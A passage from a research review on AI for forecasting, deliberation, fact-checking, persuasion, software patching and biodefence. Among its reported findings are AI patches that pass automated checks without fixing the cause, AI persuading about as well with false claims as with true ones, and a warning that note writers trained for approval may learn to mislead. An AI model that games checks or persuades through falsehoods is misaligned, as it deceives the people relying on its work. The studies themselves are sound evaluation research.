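| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

For a year the bots made no visible progress against the Pros, and then they nearly caught up. The spring 2026 result is based on ten Pros and 99 questions that resolved between January and May. Typical questions that season were how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. Individually, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

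Much of the bots' forecasting skill comes from the system built around the language model. The better bots search several news sources and average multiple forecasts, often from different companies' models. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good set-up of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AIs also came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. Entrants forecast outcomes due by September, including the price of Brent crude oil, whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres, and whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been passengers on a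 particular ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

The Cup is open to anyone, so its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and luck matters a lot in a single season. In the spring Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans had taken the first two places and an AI the third. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compared such results to exhibition matches even while the bots were leading. Metaculus users had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. That forecast received a very poor score, (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, but one bad score does not prove poor calibration.

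The Cup and the two benchmarks have different weaknesses, but in all three the best machines score close to the best humans on this kind of question. None yet shows machines clearly ahead. For a government, the difference in price may matter more. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch sells one for a few dollars and delivers it in ten minutes. A ministry could afford to ask about hundreds of risks a month instead of two or three.

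### People who forecast with AI help

The agenda proposed machines as advisers, so how well people forecast with their help matters at least as much as whether machines forecast better than people. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and Park (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters. Another group's was deliberately made overconfident and prone to ignoring base rates. The control group had a weaker model that offered no forecasts.

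Participants who had either assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group. There were only six questions, so one outlier had a large effect. When Schoenegger and Park excluded it, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one.

It is a little worrying that bad advice worked so well. Perhaps people ignored the advice and used the assistant to look things up, or even a badly instructed frontier model forecast better than most of them did. In the second case, an official might follow a bad forecast without noticing that it was bad. However, the participants were not officials and faced no consequences for being wrong.

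Expert forecasters now use AI too, mostly for research, which makes it harder to compare human and machine forecasting. For one Metaculus question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, which few human forecasters could do unaided. Halawi and colleagues' average of machine and crowd forecasts suggests that the two make somewhat different mistakes. If so, a ministry would do better to consult both, though the human forecasts may add less as the machines improve.

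### Why these scores reveal little about crises

A forecaster can ignore rare disasters and still have an excellent Brier score. Suppose a crisis has a 2% chance of happening in any given year. A forecaster who says 2% can expect a score of 0.0196, and one who says 0% can expect 0.02. The gap between the Brier scores of Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd was 75 times as large as this difference of 0.0004.

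Adding more questions helps only slowly. If a test included 100 unrelated crises of this kind, there would still be a 13% chance that none occurred, in which case the forecaster who dismissed them all would win. Logarithmic scoring rules penalize a forecast of zero much more severely, but only once a crisis has happened. Phan and colleagues themselves warned that forecasting can lead people to neglect such tail risks.

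Leaders in a crisis also ask conditional questions, such as what will happen if they blockade a port or recall an ambassador. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that the systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best humans. The institute was preparing a new test.

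Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. Navies tend to blockade ports when war is already likely, so war may often follow a blockade that did not cause it. Nobody can rerun a real crisis to check, so researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. It is not known how far skill in Freeciv carries over to a real setting such as the Taiwan Strait.

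Another limit is that the experiments cover short periods. The questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset stayed open for about 70 days on average, and the Metaculus Cup covers four months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as an open question whether good calibration on well-specified questions would extend to vaguer, long-horizon ones. Alexander says that even the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often something happened in the past, which works well unless the world is changing quickly.

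Forecasts can still be useful in a crisis. Many of the questions that arise are ordinary short-term ones, such as whether a parliament will approve a deployment by Friday or whether oil will pass a certain price, and machines can now answer these quickly and fairly well. There is least evidence that they can warn of a disaster that nobody else expects, which is the kind of warning most important to the agenda's aims.

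### From a forecast to a decision

More accurate forecasts don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose that evacuating an embassy costs $2 million and being caught there in an attack would cost $20 million. Evacuating is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 10%. If a machine raises the ambassador's estimate from 30% to 60% and the attack comes, her Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.16, but she would have evacuated anyway. If it raises her estimate from 6% to 14%, the score improves by less than half as much, but the forecast changes her decision and the staff leave before the attack.

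Someone has to choose the right questions to forecast. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers and warns that forecasts on other questions risk becoming "a parlor game". ForecastBench takes its questions from data series and public prediction markets, which is sensible because a benchmark needs many questions that resolve on time, but these sources leave out most of what a foreign minister needs to know.

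None of these benchmarks, tournaments or trials measured whether officials made better decisions. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, but offers no evidence that any decision improved as a result. A proper trial would not be very hard to design. A ministry could give machine forecasts to some randomly chosen desks, then a year later have all the desks' decisions judged by people who didn't know which desks had the forecasts.

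Even people who trust the forecasts may not act on them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander doubted that politicians would listen to accurate AI forecasters, since they already ignore accurate experts. He then asked two commercial systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement was putting a lot of money and energy into such a treaty. The systems' forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

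## Experiments on AI tools for public reasoning and decisions

The 2021 agenda proposed using AI to advise political leaders and military headquarters. Later programmes aim to give similar help to the public. They call the field AI for epistemics, meaning AI tools that help people and institutions form accurate beliefs, forecast, deliberate and decide. In experiments, AI has written group statements and corrections that people with opposing views accept. But AI is also better than expert humans at changing minds in text conversations, and false claims seem to make it about as persuasive as true ones do.

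### From leaders to everybody

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend twelve weeks in 2025 on pilot tools for epistemics and coordination. The foundation thought the work "could be decisive in averting existential risk".

Forethought had already listed fact-checkers and forecasting systems among its tools for existential security before it described particular products in *Design Sketches* (2025). One would attach context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and another would highlight sentences that persuade by misleading. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* covers individuals as well as institutions, and one of its ideas is to give everyone instant political analysis of professional quality. A tenants' association trying to understand its local councillor could then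 get the kind of help a minister already gets from analysts when a rival changes his vote.

Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* argues that if AI tools make it easy to check who is trustworthy, honesty is rewarded more, and a society that rewards honesty has a better chance of managing the arrival of more advanced AI. Suppose a company announces that its new model is safe. Readers who could see how the company's last ten safety claims turned out would know how far to trust this one, and the company would have more to lose by exaggerating. This is plausible, but the experiments so far test only whether AI can help people agree, learn or correct a false claim, not whether a society with such tools handles AI more safely.

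### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment on AI as a mediator, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. More than 5,000 people in the UK took part, discussing divisive subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage in small groups. The procedure had four steps:

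1. Each member privately wrote an opinion.
2. A language model drafted several statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support.
4. Members criticised the statement, and the language model revised it.

Group members preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. This advantage is modest, but an AI can mediate thousands of groups at once. The groups also became less divided after AI mediation, which did not happen when members only read one another's opinions.

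Agreement is a reasonable goal when people disagree about values, such as how much a country owes to newcomers. It is a worse goal for factual questions, because a group can agree on something false. The system searched for the statement members would endorse and did not check whether it was true.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes, which Buterin cited as an example of information defence, looks for a similar kind of agreement among people who never meet. Users of X rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain, the algorithm then tries to predict every rating as a sum:

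rating = μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i(user) is how generously this user rates notes compared with others. The product f(user) × f(note) measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. The note's helpfulness score, i(note), accounts for the remaining approval. X displays a note when this score passes a threshold.

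In the following invented example, users are equally generous, μ is 0.5, and f(user) is −1 for left-leaning users and +1 for right-leaning ones.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users who find it helpful | 40 of 50 | 90 of 90 |
| Right-leaning users who find it helpful | 40 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 92% |
| f(note) | 0 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness score, i(note) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

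Note B would win a simple vote, but the algorithm attributes most of its approval to viewpoint. The sum is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1 for left-leaning users and 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.2 for right-leaning users. Note A appeals to both sides equally, so all its extra approval counts towards its score. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. Meta's *Community Notes* requires the same kind of agreement between people who have disagreed before.

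One side can still block a note. If right-leaning users organised to cut their approval of Note A from 40 out of 50 to 10, its score would fall from 0.3 to 0. Columbia Journalism Review found users on Telegram trying to do this to notes that X was already displaying.

Evidence on the effects of displayed notes is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people who saw notes were less likely to believe misleading posts than a control group. It also points out that two analyses by the same researchers conflict. In the earlier one, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%. In the later one, they had no effect on engagement with misinformation. Both could be true if notes slow a post's spread once they appear but usually appear after most people have seen it. In that case, faster notes would help, and AI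 can write them quickly.

### When AI writes the notes

Since September 2025, X has let approved AI accounts propose Community Notes, but only people can rate them. Li and colleagues had argued for this division of labour a few months earlier, reasoning that people trust the notes because of who rates them rather than who drafts them.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an AI writer on X itself. (Bakker also worked on the Habermas Machine.) Over three months, their system wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using about 108,000 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral users rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. The advantage was almost as large among left-leaning users but only about 0.01 among right-leaning users, which is a weakness in a system that depends on agreement between the two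 sides.

Nevertheless, X displayed 13% of the AI's notes, compared with 18% of human notes. AI accounts could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human writers usually posted their notes first and collected more ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes had a slightly higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how many would have been displayed was too small to rule out chance.

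Critics of the AI's notes were also more likely to call them unnecessary (37% versus 26%), often because the AI had corrected a joke.

The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that over seven months, X displayed 18.0% of all AI notes and 8.9% of all human notes. These figures seem to contradict the display rates above, but they compare notes on different posts. Human volunteers write about whatever they like, while AI accounts choose from posts that users have already flagged, where a note is more likely to succeed. Li and Bakker's comparison is better evidence of the quality of the writing, and R Street's is better evidence of how much AI adds to the system.

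Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe an AI writer built by SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes that X displayed. When both it and someone else proposed a note on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Humans had written no note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note, so many of these corrections might never have existed without AI.

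To save volunteers' time, the writer also checks the first few ratings of each note and deletes notes that are likely to fail. Volunteers then have more time to rate the rest, which matters because most proposed notes never get enough ratings for a verdict.

These figures measure approval rather than accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate, so approval used to be a good guide to accuracy. But that study came before anyone trained a model to win approval. SpaceXAI trained its AI note writer on what people had previously found helpful, and Li and colleagues had warned that a model optimised this way may learn to write persuasive but false notes. Professional fact-checkers could test accuracy fairly by examining a random sample of displayed notes without knowing which ones AI wrote.

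### AI against expert persuaders

AI's persuasive ability is a good reason to take this warning seriously. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favourable results afterwards.

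In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

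| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people, compared with control | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

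Limiting the AI's speed and length worked much better. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limited AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well.

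Whether the claims were true mattered much less, as accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This weakens the case for Forethought's hope of a society that rewards honesty, because a public that cannot recognise false claims in a conversation will not reward the honest side. The checking has to come from another source, such as a note or an independent tool.

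The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Real campaigns will find it harder to get these results. The participants were paid, and their conversations on policy typically lasted 14 minutes, while most people close a chat window much sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with rich opponents, or leave citizens better informed if the AI's claims are accurate.

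### Many people, one model

Relying on AI is sensible when the AI knows more than the person asking. In Schoenegger and Park's forecasting trial, even a deliberately overconfident assistant improved people's forecasts. The danger is that people will rely on AI just as much when it is wrong. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) offers some reassurance. But people can reject bad advice only if they see some sign that it is bad, and Hackenburg's participants mostly missed the signs.

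The problem grows when everybody asks the same model. If five committee members each have a 20% chance of being wrong about a question, and their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five accept the answer of the same AI, which is also wrong 20% of the time, the committee is wrong 20% of the time and voting no longer reduces errors.

Community Notes may be moving in this direction. SpaceXAI's writer runs on versions of the company's Grok model. Li and Bakker's writer was independent of the company but also used Grok to search for evidence. In their study, 2.6% of the human notes cited Grok as a source. If volunteers ask Grok whether a note is correct, the same mistake could appear in the note, its sources and the volunteers' judgements.

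One remedy is to use AI as a critic. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it while a human rater judges. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which people improved their own notes most when AI argued with them. The critic should run on a different model from the writer. Hackenburg's results suggest also limiting the length of its messages, because the rater may otherwise side with whichever AI makes more claims.

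Control of the tools is also becoming concentrated. Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the visible notes on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. It described the people gaining this influence as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. A month later, SpaceXAI's writer alone produced more than half, according to the company's figures.

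SpaceXAI has published the AI writer's code and prompts, and the writer has to follow the same public rules as other AI accounts. Human raters can still reject anything it proposes, but they can only approve corrections that someone has written. If Grok is slow to flag falsehoods that favour its owner, human volunteers have to write those corrections, and Li and colleagues worry that volunteers will lose interest once AI does most of the writing. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the same issue for persuasion. Even if everyone has equal access to the best AI, its supplier can decide which positions it will argue for.

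### Whether the effects last

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best evidence of a lasting improvement in beliefs. About 2,200 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed their reasons with an AI. Among those whose AI argued against the theory, belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. However, Costello and other colleagues reported in 2026 that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracies when they argue for them.

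For ordinary political learning, AI may add little to what people can already do. Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that talking to AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A 1.9-point change from one short chat could matter if people have such chats every week, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects add up. A change of opinion on a policy is also not necessarily an improvement.

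None of these studies shows that AI led to better decisions after the experiment ended. The donation experiment came closest to testing this, because it measured what people did with real money and repeated the choice about four and a half months later. Each participant received another £1 to keep or donate, and neither the conversations with the AI nor those with canvassers had a detectable effect on this second choice.

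## Controlled tests of AI defence in software and biology

It is easier to tell whether AI has repaired a program than whether it has improved somebody's opinion, because researchers can rerun the program and see whether it still fails. In tests on software with known flaws, the best AI systems now repair most of those flaws. But about a third or more of the patches that stop the original failure fail stricter checks. A large biology trial tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, which is a question about misuse rather than defence.

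### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), several of whom were on the winning team or among the organisers, describe the competition in *SoK*. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, which lasted about 143 hours. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

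The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. They wrote most of these flaws specially, so that no model could have seen the repairs in its training data. In some tasks a system had to search a whole program, which could run to 4.9 million lines, and in others only a recent change. A typical system worked in this order:

1. It fed the program huge numbers of varied inputs, while language models looked for suspicious code.
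2. It submitted an input that made the program fail, as proof that the flaw was real.
3. It wrote a patch, rebuilt the program and checked that the same input no longer caused a failure.
4. It ran the program's own tests, to see whether everything else still worked, and submitted the patch.

A patch earned between 3 and 6 points and a proof only 1 or 2, so the rules favoured repair over discovery. Systems could also earn points for judging warnings from other tools and for linking each patch to the right proof. Slow submissions earned less. The penalty for mistakes was mild, since a system that was wrong half the time on a task lost only 6% of its score on that task. Volunteer maintainers would probably be less tolerant of a system if they had to reject half its patches.

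DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the final results.

| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, semifinal (2024) | 37% | 25% |
| Planted flaws, final (2025) | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws that nobody had planted | 18 | 11 |

The systems patched 68% of all 63 flaws, though one sentence in the announcement gives that figure as a share of the flaws they identified. They patched 80% of the 54 they found. These totals combine the results of seven systems, so a maintainer who ran only one should expect it to find and patch fewer flaws.

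The real flaws are better evidence of usefulness because nobody planted them for the systems to find. But the total number of real flaws is unknown, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches, more than DARPA announced. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, all 11 patches in the official count were for Java programs. The systems also found six real flaws in C programs but patched none of them.

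DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. In the presentation, a task is any successful proof, patch, judgement or link, so this is not the cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. A single system would probably have cost less per flaw, because the seven teams often patched the same ones.

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability, so it is only a rough measure of the difference in skill. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, and they think this probably stopped the systems that finished second and third. Another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in the code that submitted them.

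Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find or fix. When Zhang and colleagues later tried standard methods, feeding in varied inputs found 34 of the 63. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, repaired 33 when given the proofs. Language models were most useful where an input had to obey complicated rules, such as the format of a PDF file, before it could reach the flaw. Six of the seven systems found between 7 and 16 flaws that varied inputs alone had missed. But the final mainly tested whether AI could do fairly ordinary security work unsupervised for six days, which is a large part of what a hospital or a water company would need from it.

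### What counts as a repair

A patch can stop a failure without removing its cause. In the follow-up tests by Zhang and colleagues, 53 of Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check, but experts who read them judged 20 of them wrong. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, a common bad patch stopped the loop after a fixed number of rounds but left the mistake that caused it. Even the more accurate systems in the final got 16 to 21% of their patches wrong.

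Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much the verdict depends on the check. They collected 112 real flaws that developers had already fixed, had AI models fix them again, and put each patch through four checks:

1. The program still has to build.
2. The input that exposed the flaw must not cause a failure in ten runs.
3. The program has to pass the tests it already had.
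4. It also has to pass the tests that its developers wrote for their own fix.

One of their examples shows what the last check adds. PHP, a language for websites, has a function that lists the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other an empty list. A cautious patch could reject any pair of endpoints of different types and would pass the first three checks. But PHP is supposed to accept a number together with a numeral written as text, so the patch would break websites that relied on this and would fail the developers' test.

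| Model | Stops the known failure | Passes the existing tests | Passes the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

The newest of these models succeeded in almost every case by the easiest measure, but a third of its apparently successful patches failed the developers' tests. Those tests may be too strict as a measure of security, since the cautious PHP patch does close the hole. They measure whether a patch produces the behaviour maintainers want, which matters because a maintainer who has been sent a patch that breaks customers' websites may not install the next one.

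Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the security and behaviour of AI-repaired software separately on 213 tasks in *PatchBench*. To test security, they generated variants of the input that caused each failure, typically a few dozen. To test behaviour, they ran ordinary inputs through the AI's version and a carefully repaired version and compared the results. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original failure in 97.2% of tasks but stopped all the variants in only 81.7%. In about one task in six, therefore, an attacker who changed the input slightly could still have caused a failure. The agent preserved normal behaviour in 70.9% of tasks and passed both checks in 59.2%.

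These tasks are harder than average by design. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from where the program fails, because agents tend to patch whatever the error report points to. They also moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published fixes, so some of those agents may have memorised the fixes.

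The researchers also tested the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge with newer language models. Team Atlanta's system solved 48.4% of the tasks, and the other two solved 42.7% and 29.6%. All three did worse than Codex, a general coding tool. For patching, at least, a better model with a simple tool now seems to work better than the elaborate systems the teams built around the models of 2025.

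Both benchmarks give the agent a report of the flaw, which defenders often don't have. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a program and a description of the threats it faces, but did not tell them what was wrong, where, or in how many places. The agents had an hour to both find and repair the flaws, two steps that the AI Cyber Challenge scored separately. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts. It solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts.

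The higher figure is less useful to a maintainer than it looks, because the benchmark uses a hidden checker to identify which of the four patches worked. A maintainer with four different patches would have to work that out without the checker.

Price may matter more than the top score. Opus 5.5 cost $1.85 per attempt, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.04 and succeeded in 57.6% of its attempts. At that price, even a volunteer project could run it after every code change, though the volunteers would still have to review the results, about 42% of which would be wrong.

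### Why an attack score cannot be subtracted from a defence score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two newer models had exceeded the trend. One of them, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours.

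AISI also has models attack simulated company networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. But the networks had no active defences, and the model started with access to them. AISI cautions that its results do not show how well models would do against defended real-world systems.

These results can't be compared directly with the patching scores to see who is ahead, because AISI's main measure is in minutes of expert work and the benchmarks' is a percentage of tasks. The tests also used different models and different targets, which were networks for AISI and programs for CWE-bench.

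Subtraction would fail even if both scores were percentages of the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers can exploit 60 of them, and defenders correctly patch 67. Subtraction puts the defenders ahead by seven, but 33 flaws are still open, and the attackers may be able to exploit anywhere from none to all of these. The number depends on how far the two sides succeed on the same flaws, which the two scores don't measure.

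Repeated attempts also help attackers more than defenders. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that attackers can tell when an attack has succeeded, while a patch that blocks one attack may leave others open. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. If a defender has to repair the same mistake in four places, with a 90% chance of getting each one right, the chance of closing all four is only 66%, and nothing alerts the defender if one stays open. So a program can be quite likely to be open to attack even with a defence score of 90%. A patch in a benchmark also protects nobody until people install it, and that delay strongly affects the outcome in the models of attack and defence.

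A better test would have one AI repair a program and another attack the repaired version. Researchers could measure how often the attacker still gets in, and whether that rate rises or falls when both sides get a better model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions could let systems attack one another's patches, and AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks.

### A trial with laboratory beginners

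Biology experiments are slower and harder to repeat. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

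The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). There were too few successes to rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

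There were signs that AI helped slightly. People with AI more often succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this difference could be due to chance. They also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish it. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

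The trial is somewhat reassuring about beginners who used the AI models of mid-2025. It provides little evidence about experts, who can spot a wrong sequence, or about current models, since the ones tested are now more than a year old. The result also weakens some hopes for decentralized defence. Buterin wants communities to be able to make their own vaccines. Growing cells and assembling DNA are useful for that too, so if AI gave beginners little help with these skills, it also gave little help to well-meaning beginners.

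The trial by Hong and colleagues provides far less evidence about defence than the software tests do. CWE-bench alone scored 11,000 attempted repairs by 11 agents. The trial was not designed to test defence and scored no defensive tasks, so its results do not show whether AI can detect an outbreak sooner, recognise a dangerous DNA order, or design an effective vaccine.

Each of those abilities needs its own test. Tests of outbreak detection on old health records would have the same leakage problem as forecasting tests on past events. Testing DNA order screening is closer to testing software, since researchers can mix dangerous sequences with harmless ones and count the mistakes. They would have to report false alarms as well as misses. If one order in 100,000 is dangerous, a screener that catches 95% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones produces about a thousand false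 alarms for every dangerous order it catches.

Vaccine design is the hardest to test, because a design that scores well in computer tests may not work in people. Hong and colleagues found a similar gap in laboratory work. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning, but they did not significantly raise the number of beginners who completed the work.

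## What happened when defensive AI was deployed

In 2026, AI companies withheld some models from the public but gave selected defenders access to them. The defenders found software flaws much faster than people could repair them. Repairing a flaw takes more than writing a patch that passes a benchmark's checks. People also have to confirm that the flaw is real, agree on a repair, release it and get the owners of millions of machines to install it.

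### Who received the models

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It gives chosen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. According to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), 12 companies joined at the start, including Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain software. Participants were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic promised to share what it learned with the whole industry. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined later.

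OpenAI's cybersecurity programme Daybreak and its Patch the Planet initiative both helped repair PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation used Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reported flaws and the attacks that exploit them. Calif, a security company that audited PHP, used OpenAI's models through Patch the Planet.

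In biology, OpenAI launched Rosalind Biodefense in May 2026. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two ways to get access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. Developers of defensive tools can apply from any country, and OpenAI pays for access for those who pass its vetting. Selected agencies of the US government and its allies can use the model for public health and biodefence. OpenAI calls this "defensive acceleration", but one company vets every user, so the programme lacks the decentralization that Buterin wanted from d/acc.

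Early users include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is examining whether AI can help it choose better candidates for treatments, and CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemics. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* adds that Fourth Eon and SecureDNA are using GPT-Rosalind to screen DNA orders. This work is still in progress, and OpenAI's announcement gives no example of a treatment the model helped produce or an outbreak it helped detect, so the evidence from deployment is almost entirely about software.

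### Thousands of findings, hundreds of fixes

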